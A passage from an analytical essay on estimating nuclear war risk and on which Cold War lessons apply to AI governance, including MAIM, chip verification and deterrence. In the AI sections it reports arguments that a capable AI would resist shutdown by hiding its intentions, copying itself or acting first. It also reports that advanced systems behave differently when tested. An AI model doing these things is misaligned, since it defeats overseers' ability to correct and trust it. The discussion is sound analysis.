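*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains where these inputs came from. Hellman counted three starting events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year: the Cuban missile crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's missile defence system in eastern Europe. Only the first became a major crisis, which gives a probability of 0.33 for that step. There are no historical counts for the last two steps, because no such crisis has led anyone to use a nuclear weapon. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), Hellman based the range for first use on the events of the Cuban missile crisis and its participants' accounts.

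Baum and colleagues think Hellman should have given ranges for the first two inputs as well, since history could easily have produced one starting event or five. But the number of starting events cancels out, because there was one crisis in 50 years whether it grew out of one of three events or one of ten. The estimate depends on how many crises like the Cuban missile crisis there were and how likely such a crisis is to end in nuclear war.

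Hellman puts the chance that such a crisis ends in full-scale nuclear war between 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and 25% (0.5 × 0.5). The low end matches McGeorge Bundy's view that the risk in 1962 might have been as large as one in a hundred. The high end would follow from Kennedy's upper figure, an even chance of war, if half of such wars became nuclear. Hellman's highest estimate is 25 times his lowest entirely because people disagree about the 1962 crisis.

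The number of crises is also a matter of judgement. Someone might add the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the American nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. Changing only that assumption triples the annual risk:

| Crises like Cuba in 50 years | Annual risk of full-scale nuclear war | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |
| Three | 0.06% to 1.5% | 6% to 78% |

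The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War doesn't show which of these figures is right. Even at a risk of 1.5% a year, the chance of getting through those 42 years without one would have been 53%. Adding crises to an estimate without revising its other inputs may also be a mistake, because each added crisis is another that ended without nuclear use.

In a summary of the analysis, Hellman called his range a lower bound because it covers only one route to war. He compared the danger to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001% a year. Engineers can test the parts of a power plant, but Hellman had to guess half of his inputs. His range is a lower bound on the total risk only if he hasn't overestimated the risk from crises like the Cuban missile crisis.

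### False alarms from 1977 to 1983

A country could also start a nuclear war in the belief that it was retaliating. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the risk of this between the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They followed a false alarm up the American chain of command:

1. One type of sensor shows a possible attack, and the operators hold a conference to investigate.
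2. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm it, they hold a threat assessment conference.
3. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

Barrett and colleagues used American data from 1977 to 1983, when operators held between 43 and 255 of the lowest-level conferences a year. Operators also held two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues assumed that these rates still applied and that the Russian system worked in much the same way. For the later steps, where they had essentially no failures to count, they started with Laplace's prior and updated it on the alarms that had gone no further.

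The median estimate of the annual risk was 0.9%, and the mean was 2%. The 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with 42 years without a nuclear war.

The estimate by Barrett and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption that leaders might believe a false alarm even when relations were good. If leaders would launch only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 is evidence on both sides, because the alarm reached President Yeltsin when relations were fairly good, but he didn't launch.

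In this model, halving the number of false alarms doesn't halve the risk, because a record with fewer alarms also gives less reason to trust the people who dismissed them, as with undiscovered near misses.

Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give less weight to particular results than to ranges and trends. For example, they found that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. The comparison is useful even if both numbers are too high.

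### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Hellman's model covers crises and Barrett's covers false alarms, while Baum and colleagues tried to include every important route to nuclear war between any countries. They grouped their 14 scenarios by what the country that strikes first believes. In six of them, that country knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons but decides to use its own. This can happen in a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, and the escalation may be deliberate or unintended.

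In the other eight scenarios, the country wrongly thinks another state has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four begin with a real nuclear explosion that isn't an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, human error, faulty equipment or a harmless event such as the launch of a research rocket.

Baum and colleagues matched these scenarios to 60 historical incidents, beginning with the bombing of Japan. They declined to derive a probability from the incidents because that would have required judging how close each one came to nuclear war, which experts disagree about. They also warned against simply counting the incidents, because they thought they had found most of the relevant conventional wars but few of the incidents related to nuclear terrorism, and because they had found more American cases due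 to the United States' relative openness.

They also rejected the simplest historical estimate, one nuclear war in 72 years, or 1.4% a year. Most of their reasons are good. For example, in 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons and no one could retaliate, which can't be true again while several countries have them. But they also argued that a worse history might have left nobody to observe it, and Thomas's argument about the anthropic shadow has since undermined that reason.

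### What do forecasters and nuclear experts expect?

Surveys avoid the need for a single model by letting each person combine the evidence in their own way. The largest is by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), who reported it in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Between March and May 2024 they asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They put the question to nuclear experts, to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They also collected results from earlier surveys, which asked about different events:

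| Year | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% |
| 2005 | 79 experts on non-proliferation and national security | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% |
| 2022 | 12 experts on the subject | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% |
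| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% |
| 2024 | 401 members of the public | The same | 10% |

Spread evenly over 21 years, the 2024 medians come to about 0.24% a year for experts, 0.05% for superforecasters and 0.5% for the public. All three fall within Hellman's original range. Barrett's median of 0.9% a year would mean a 17% chance of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia by 2045. That is far above the experts' median for all causes, but Barrett and colleagues counted any launch in response to a false alarm, regardless of how many people it killed.

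The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 18.5% or more. The superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it mainly on questions settled within months. Harvard's Belfer Center later announced a seminar on an article, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, with the same medians of 5% and 1%. These appear to come from the same survey, so they shouldn't count as independent support.

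### How respondents used the past

People who gave low forecasts tended to cite the success of deterrence and the fact that no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945. People who gave high forecasts mostly cited present conditions, especially tensions between nuclear powers and the collapse of arms control. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, participants in the 2022 tournament weren't sure how to work out a base rate for such a rare event.

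The written explanations that Williams and colleagues published show how easily forecasters can misuse this record. One respondent, who forecast less than 1%, noted that "in almost 79 years it has not happened once", then counted 20-odd close calls and concluded that the chance was below 5%. But the 5% figure is for the chance that any one close call ends in disaster. A forecast for 2045 also requires an estimate of how many close calls to expect.

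Another respondent estimated about one close call a year, including hidden ones and those in smaller nuclear states. The respondent assumed that only one in roughly 20 years would lead to catastrophe, and so forecast 5%. But that rate is a risk of 5% a *year*, which would make a catastrophe by 2045 more likely than not.

A third respondent put the chance that a nuclear weapon would explode by accident before 2030 at 21.7%, using the recent annual rate from a record of 39 nuclear accidents. None of those accidents had caused a nuclear explosion, so 21.7% is the chance of another accident, not of an explosion. Other respondents counted no explosions in the same history and gave less than 0.1%.

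Another forecaster drew on the story of President Nixon's depression and drinking in his last days in office. The forecaster expected up to 38 new leaders of nuclear powers over the next 20 years, and gave each a 4% chance of being depressed and, if depressed, a 1% chance of launching a weapon. This put the chance of a launch by a depressed leader at 1.52%, half of the total forecast of 3.04%. Such precision is hard to justify when so much of the total rests on one anecdote.

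### Twenty orders of magnitude

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate the probability of each step in a chain much like Hellman's. At three workshops in 2024, 36 experts considered hypothetical crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance that violence would escalate from one level to the next, up to nuclear attacks on an American state.

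For one crisis involving China, the highest estimate of the probability of all-out nuclear war was about 100 billion billion times the lowest. Some of that gap is between estimates that all mean "practically never", but large disagreements remained when the researchers left out the most extreme answers. Nuclear specialists as a group were neither more nor less worried than the others. The researchers explain that forecasters normally learn from feedback, but there have been too few crises in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible for them to learn from.

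Experts don't agree about the last step in Hellman's chain either. In about two thirds of the Carnegie answers, a war that turned nuclear was most likely to stop after the enemy's first use in the region. Yet 56% of the experts Williams and colleagues surveyed chose the statement that any deliberate use would very probably lead to further nuclear strikes. The definitions may explain part of the difference, since the Carnegie researchers counted even a test explosion outside a country's own territory as nuclear use. Neither group could consult a past case, because no two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes.

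These estimates matter because governments act on them. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that President Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie researchers say the estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Russians withdrew from the city that November, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

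### What has changed by late 2026?

Hellman and Barrett modelled a rivalry between two countries. Williams and colleagues asked experts which rivalry would be to blame if a nuclear catastrophe happened by 2045. The experts typically gave Russia and NATO only 20 to 25%. They gave the Korean Peninsula about as much and divided most of the rest among India and Pakistan, China and the United States, and Israel and Iran. If they are right, even a perfect model of the old American–Russian rivalry would cover about a quarter of the danger.

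China is the largest addition. The Pentagon estimated that it had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. Foreign Policy's *How Worried Should We Be About Nuclear War?* (February 2026) reported that the build-up was still rapid and that several countries without nuclear weapons were discussing whether to acquire them. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) states that all nuclear-armed states are increasing their capabilities. Even so, the world has about 12,000 warheads, down from around 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s.

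New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, but these stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's expiry is a bigger change from the past three decades than from the Cold War. No treaty limited these forces before 1972. The first agreement to limit them expired in 1977, and the United States never ratified its successor, although both governments observed the limits for some years. An estimate based on the Cold War therefore already includes many years without a treaty in force.

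There have also been new crises. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The fighting, their most serious in decades, ended in a ceasefire. In 2026 Biddle claimed that AI had helped bring the United States and China close to war. In Ukraine, Russia has been fighting a country armed by three nuclear powers.

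The 2024 survey came before some of these events, but Williams and colleagues asked how certain developments would change people's forecasts. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. The median expert gave only a 5% chance to fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year by 2030, but thought it would triple the risk.

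### Does the old record still apply?

The best reason to think the Cold War record still applies today is that the main restraint remains, since Russia and the United States can still destroy each other after absorbing a first strike. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when losing, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 adds some evidence of restraint outside the US-Soviet rivalry, since it stopped within days.

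China's build-up could even make the Cold War comparison fit better. Some respondents in Williams's survey feared that in a war over Taiwan, China might have to choose between using its nuclear weapons and losing them. A larger force that could survive an American attack would reduce that pressure, as such forces did for the superpowers. But if China felt safe from nuclear attack, it might be more willing to start a conventional war.

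People who think today's danger differs from that of the Cold War can point out that deterrence is harder with three large nuclear powers than with two. If the United States builds enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, each will face a much larger American force and may build more in response. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their leaders would have less time to check an alarm than Soviet or American leaders had. The norm against nuclear use might also have the least effect when it is most needed. Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally thought it would have little influence on an American president deciding how to answer a nuclear attack.

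The experts in the 2024 survey split almost evenly on deterrence. Asked to choose the statement closest to their view, 36% said it can be robust, 33% said it is inherently fragile, and 31% said it could work but isn't safe at present.

The effect of this dispute on an estimate depends on a person's starting assumptions. In the earlier example with three possible levels of risk, the Cold War record lowered the average estimate from 2.7% a year to 1.7%, so someone who decides the record is irrelevant to today's rivalries goes back to 2.7%. Discarding the record would raise the annual risk from 2.3% to 50% for someone who started with Laplace's assumption. Anyone whose estimate depends that heavily on the record needs very good reasons to think it still applies.

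### Why a long average can mislead

Baum and colleagues use baseball to show that an accurate long-run average can be a poor guide to a particular year. By early 2018 the Cleveland Indians had won two World Series in 114 years, an average of 1.8% a year. But they had a good team that season, and bookmakers gave them a one in six chance of winning.

The same is true of nuclear war, and a model by Barrett and colleagues gives an idea of how much the danger might vary. They assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would last 13 to 30 days, and that the chance of one starting in any year was most likely 2% and at most 6%. On average, that amounts to about 14 hours of crisis a year. Those 14 hours account for roughly half of the mean annual risk of war, which is 2%, so in the model an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. If crises became three times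 as frequent and nothing else changed, the annual risk of war would rise from 2% to about 4%.

An average risk is still useful for decisions that will last for decades, such as whether to build a new type of missile, because nobody knows when the next crisis will come. It is much less useful to a leader during a crisis. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a risk of 0.1% a year as a "time horizon" of 1,000 years, but cautions that this doesn't mean we should expect to survive that long, because the risk changes.

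In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every 15 years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now pulling the trigger once for every year of the war. With one bullet in six chambers, that is an increase from about 1.2% a year to 17%. The war continued for at least three more years without nuclear use. At 17% a year, there was still a 58% chance of that, so the outcome is only weak evidence that he was too pessimistic.

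Some forecasters now try to follow the risk as it changes. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes how one group broke the India–Pakistan tensions and the Israel–Iran conflict into earlier warning events and produced forecasts within 12 hours. Forecasters can quickly learn whether they were right about such events, unlike with a forecast of nuclear war by 2045. To estimate the risk of nuclear war, they would still need to know how often these events lead to it, and so far none has.

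## Which lessons of the Cold War carry over to artificial intelligence?

Forecasters of nuclear war can at least use the history of nuclear weapons. Advanced AI has hardly any history, so people working out how to govern it often draw on nuclear history instead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do this.

### How 43 studies use nuclear history

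Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined to include the Cold War's arms races. She left out works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and works that made no recommendations about AI.

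Those rules favour people who find the comparison useful. Someone who said only that nuclear history had nothing to offer would not be among the 43. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, but it can't show how many reject it.

Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address:

- *The early years of a powerful technology.* Several studies look at the period from 1938 to 1945, when physicists knew that an atomic bomb might be possible but nobody had tested one.
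- *International security.* Researchers apply ideas such as deterrence to the rivalry between the United States and China.
- *International institutions and agreements.* A favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
- *Safety rules within a country.* These studies draw on the regulation of nuclear power, and often of aviation and medicines too.

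Critics say nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the lessons of the Cold War to carry over. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base policy on the comparison, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz accepts that the differences are large, but she found that researchers use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

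People working on AI policy can use the Cold War comparison to borrow concepts and to learn what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and anyone drafting an AI treaty can learn from that. Finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. The comparison can also make bold ideas respectable, since serious people in the 1940s proposed giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

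### Can a loose likeness help to measure a risk?

Hatz's claim is about policy, and it is much weaker when applied to estimates of risk. People can judge a policy borrowed from the Cold War, such as an inspection scheme, by whether it would work for AI. But the only support for a probability borrowed from that period is the history itself. If the causes of the Cold War peace are missing for AI, that peace is not evidence about AI.

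The Cold War is much weaker evidence about AI if the same restraints may not apply. In the earlier example with three possible levels of annual risk, the Cold War lowered the average estimate from 2.7% to 1.7%. Suppose someone starts with the same three levels for a catastrophe caused by AI, and thinks there is a one in five chance that whatever kept the Cold War peaceful will restrain AI equally well. The Cold War then lowers her estimate for AI only from 2.7% to 2.5%.

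Concepts borrowed from the Cold War can still help in judging whether a risk might rise or fall. One model in Hatz's review combines features of a nuclear arms race with those of a race for a patent. It implies that investing in safety can sometimes increase the danger, because the investment encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. But the model gives no basis for judging whether the danger is one in ten or one in a thousand.

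Some comparisons also assume the size of the risk that an estimate is supposed to establish. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, choose nuclear arms control as their main precedent partly because it deals with existential-level risks comparable to those of military AI. That is a sensible way to choose where to look for ideas, but the comparison can't then be used to estimate how large AI's risks are, because it already assumes they are comparable to nuclear ones.

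The political scientist Seva Gunitsky objects to the extinction percentages of September 2026 for a related reason. *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) distinguishes risk, where people know the distribution of outcomes, from uncertainty, where they have no cases to construct one from. Gunitsky classes existential threats as uncertainty. He doesn't mind percentages as long as everyone understands that they express a degree of confidence and aren't like the odds of a lottery.

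### Five restraints and two dangers

People have proposed at least five causes of restraint in the Cold War, and whether each applies to AI depends on the danger being considered. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish dangers familiar from past arms races, such as a war between rivals, from the new danger of losing control of AI systems far more intelligent than people.

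| Possible cause of restraint in the Cold War | Between states competing over AI | Between people and a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each side could destroy the other | Still present | Probably absent |
| Governments controlled the weapons | Weaker, because companies build the systems | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Each side could see and count the other's weapons | Weak for software, better for chips | Weak, because systems may behave differently when tested |
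| Hiroshima showed everyone the danger | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Leaders had decades to learn | Probably less time | Perhaps only one chance |

### What does an AI have to lose?

Mutual vulnerability between the great powers will probably survive more powerful AI. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues this in a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, with no way to test the plan realistically. The rival could use decoys, move its missiles unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

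But deterrence depends on what leaders believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND (not the John Mueller who compares AI warnings with failed prophecies), points out that a country might attack because it fears losing its deterrent, even if the fear is technically unfounded. Both lessons carry over to AI. Retaliation still makes war between the United States and China a terrible idea, but a government that mistakenly believes it is about to be disarmed still has a reason to act first.

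Gunitsky describes nuclear deterrence as a system in which each country puts itself up as collateral. A misaligned AI has no territory, population or cities to offer. He argues that threatening to switch it off would deter it only if it anticipated the punishment and valued its own continued existence. He doubts that a system whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can be copied to another server has a survival instinct.

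An AI might not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Rendall and colleagues note that being switched off would prevent an AI from achieving almost any goal, so a capable system would have a strong incentive to avoid it. The threat of shutdown would therefore give the system a reason to obey, but also a reason to hide its intentions, copy itself elsewhere or act before anyone can shut it down.

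Neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first, but in a conflict between people and a superintelligent AI, whichever side acted first could win outright. The threat of shutdown works best on systems that care about being shut down and are too weak to prevent it. Some future systems may fit that description for a while, but a superintelligence would not.

Gunitsky thinks the relationship between civilians and their armed forces is a better comparison. A government gives power to a military that could overthrow it, and the abilities that make the military useful also make it dangerous. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the command, which makes their armies worse at fighting. To keep an AI safe, developers similarly restrict what it can do.

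This comparison avoids only part of the problem. According to the theory Gunitsky cites, soldiers obey partly because they expect their superiors to detect and punish disobedience. If an AI has nothing to lose, the threat of punishment won't make it obey either. The restrictions carry over better, because dividing an agent's powers limits the harm it can do whether or not it fears punishment.

Losing mutual vulnerability would also affect agreements, which the survival argument treats as a separate cause of restraint. One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If so, the treaty was partly a result of deterrence. The United States and China might not reach a comparable agreement on AI until both believe that a lead in AI can't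 protect them.

### Presidents and chief executives

Governments built nuclear weapons and have always decided whether to use them, whereas private companies build the most powerful AI systems. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons have neglected three subjects: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project, modelled on the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

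Gibbons finds the comparison helpful up to a point on the question of command. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a system that may eventually harm millions of people. In both cases, a great deal depends on one person. But a launch kills people directly, whereas most of the harm she has in mind comes later, when other people use a released system to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

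One person's restraint also achieves less when there are many decision-makers. When Kennedy decided not to bomb Cuba, no other American could bomb it instead. If the head of one AI company holds back a dangerous system, a competitor may still release something similar. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%.

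Nuclear safety rules are easier to copy for AI than the measurements behind them. Regulators require the operator of a nuclear power plant to show in advance that the plant's risks stay below a set level, and several researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to do the same. Engineers can test a plant's pumps and valves, but Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for examining the inner workings of AI systems cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

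The Manhattan Project has become a model for American AI policy. Gibbons cites a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison implies that an enemy is racing to build the same technology. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had found that the Germans were nowhere near building one. Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

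The Manhattan Project also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on a lead in AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study is among Hatz's 43, points out that Soviet spies obtained the project's secrets despite its extreme security. Some people hope that the leading country or company could use its head start to make AI safe before finishing it, but if it left safety until the last stage, its rivals might be too close behind to allow much time.

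Manhattan Project physicists worried for a while that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is over 30,000 times as high. His estimate is less reliable, since physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, but people who cite the Manhattan Project to justify speed seldom mention Compton's limit.

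### Counting missiles and counting chips

Inspectors could verify Cold War arms agreements because weapons are physical objects. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off.

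Arms control would be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and few uses, while military and civilian AI are often the same. Checking that a rival has no dangerous AI could therefore require access to its military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading countries and companies form a cartel and agree to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware.

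Even a developer with full access may not know what its own system will do. Inspecting a missile doesn't change its range, but Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

Chips are more promising because developers need huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. Mauricio Baker, another of the researchers Hatz reviewed, thinks inspectors could make the problem no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods in time. But chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect than uranium. And once someone publishes a trained model's weights, controlling the chips used to train it achieves much less.

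The superpowers couldn't see each other's weapons clearly at first, either. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which satellite photographs later showed didn't exist. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers didn't know how many tactical warheads were in Cuba. The United States and the Soviet Union got through their worst crisis before they could count each other's weapons reliably, so that ability can't fully explain why they avoided war, though it better explains the treaties that followed.

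### Is AI waiting for its Hiroshima?

Everyone could see photographs of what a single bomb had done to Hiroshima. Several researchers in Hatz's review think AI is harder to govern because nothing has produced similar agreement about its dangers.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, agrees that AI has no such example, but she thinks the usual story, in which world leaders saw the ruins of Hiroshima and decided to stop the spread of the bomb, is too simple. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his own bomb programme. Several founders of the nuclear order thought the bomb's spread was unstoppable, and the IAEA opened only in 1957.

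A frightening demonstration can encourage imitation as well as restraint. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should be ready to use AI accidents to bring it about. An accident that killed thousands might lead to a ban, but it might also convince governments that they needed AI as a weapon, especially if a rival's system had caused the deaths.

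Humanity also can't learn from extinction as it learned from Hiroshima, because no one would survive. The bomb of August 1945 destroyed one city, and the rest of the world could reflect on what had happened. An AI accident could do the same, but such an accident wouldn't prove that AI could kill everyone, just as Hiroshima didn't prove that a nuclear war could.

### Fourteen years to a hotline

The superpowers were slow to improve their procedures for managing nuclear danger, and took 14 years from the first Soviet nuclear test to install the hotline. Rendall and colleagues say these procedures, which took decades to develop and were imperfect, have no equivalent for AI more advanced than people.

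According to one forecast, AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, 14 years of change would happen in about 17 months, while governments would presumably still negotiate at the usual speed. AI might help them monitor agreements and analyse proposals faster, but it couldn't do much to shorten the time leaders need to trust each other, or to trust the AI.

In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps questions whether more time would make the world safer. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before artificial general intelligence when nobody knows what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety. The Cold War partly supports both views. The years of the imaginary missile gap were dangerous partly because each side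 was guessing, but replacing the guesses with knowledge took time.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a long period without disaster. Rendall and colleagues say that the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever, though its eventual failure is a "statistical near-certainty". They fear that apparent success in aligning AI would make people equally complacent. Eventual failure is nearly certain only if the annual risk stays above some minimum. If the risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the chance that deterrence would ever fail would be about 18%. Complacency is dangerous because it makes such a decline less likely.

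### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people want to build a new form of mutual vulnerability instead of waiting to see whether the old one is enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, under the name mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It works like this:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
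2. Rival countries know this and watch each other's AI projects.
3. If one country seems to be making a bid for superintelligence, the others sabotage its project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary.
4. Each country expects this, so none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such a situation will arise by itself, but that governments should make it more stable. They recommend agreeing on a series of increasingly severe responses, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and giving rivals enough information to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

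MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens sabotage before a dangerous system exists, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM and compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. It says that the parallel with mutual assured destruction was only a teaching aid, and that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the conditions nuclear deterrence required. This is a reasonable defence, but if MAIM doesn't depend on those conditions, the success of nuclear deterrence is not evidence that MAIM will work.

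The main criticism of superintelligence deterrence is that countries can't observe each other's progress well enough. Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A country could count a rival's chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. It could also mistake a large commercial project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it.

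Suppose one in 100 large computing projects is a real bid for superintelligence. Spies correctly identify 90% of the real bids and wrongly flag 5% of the other projects. Then only about 15% of the projects they flag are real bids. Cold War warning systems had a similar problem, but their false alarms became obvious within half an hour, when no missiles landed. A false alarm about a secret AI project might never be disproved, and the country that raised it would face growing pressure to act.

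Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for openness would improve visibility. They also offer a clear point at which to intervene, when AI systems begin to design their successors without human involvement. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, leaving time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that outsiders could monitor limits like this one or that sabotage would reliably stop the work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might not know who had attacked it.

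Another criticism, from researchers at RAND, is about incentives. A country that gives up its project loses the project, which is also what happens if a rival sabotages it. Let V be the value a government puts on winning the race, s the chance that sabotage succeeds, and c whatever sabotage costs the country beyond what it would lose by stopping. Continuing is then worthwhile if

(1 − s) × V > s × c.

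If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, a government should still continue if the gain from success, V, is more than nine times the loss from being sabotaged, c. In a nuclear war, c is the destruction of the country, so almost no gain justifies the risk. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), c may be a few wrecked buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still slow a determined rival by making it spend money on protecting its data centres, and that harsher steps could follow if it refused to stop. Harsher steps raise c, but they also bring the two countries closer to war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of sabotage.

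### A nuclear winter instead of a nuclear war

All these comparisons treat an AI catastrophe as something one party does to another. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to this in their 2024 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, republished by CISAC. They argue that AI's dangers look less like a nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, in which damage spreads unpredictably through the systems everyone depends on. Their examples include disinformation and the political polarisation that social media algorithms encourage.

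If they are right, the survival argument is much less relevant. Cold War leaders prevented a single, recognisable act, the first use of a nuclear weapon. Public trust can decay without any such act, and there is no moment when someone like Petrov could refuse to pass on the alarm. The luck argument is also weaker, because a slow decline might produce no near misses to count.

The comparison has a weakness, because preventing nuclear war also prevents nuclear winter, whereas the harms Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe have many causes. Those harms also fall far short of extinction. Someone who fears a sudden loss of control over superintelligence could accept everything in the essay about disinformation and still be just as afraid.

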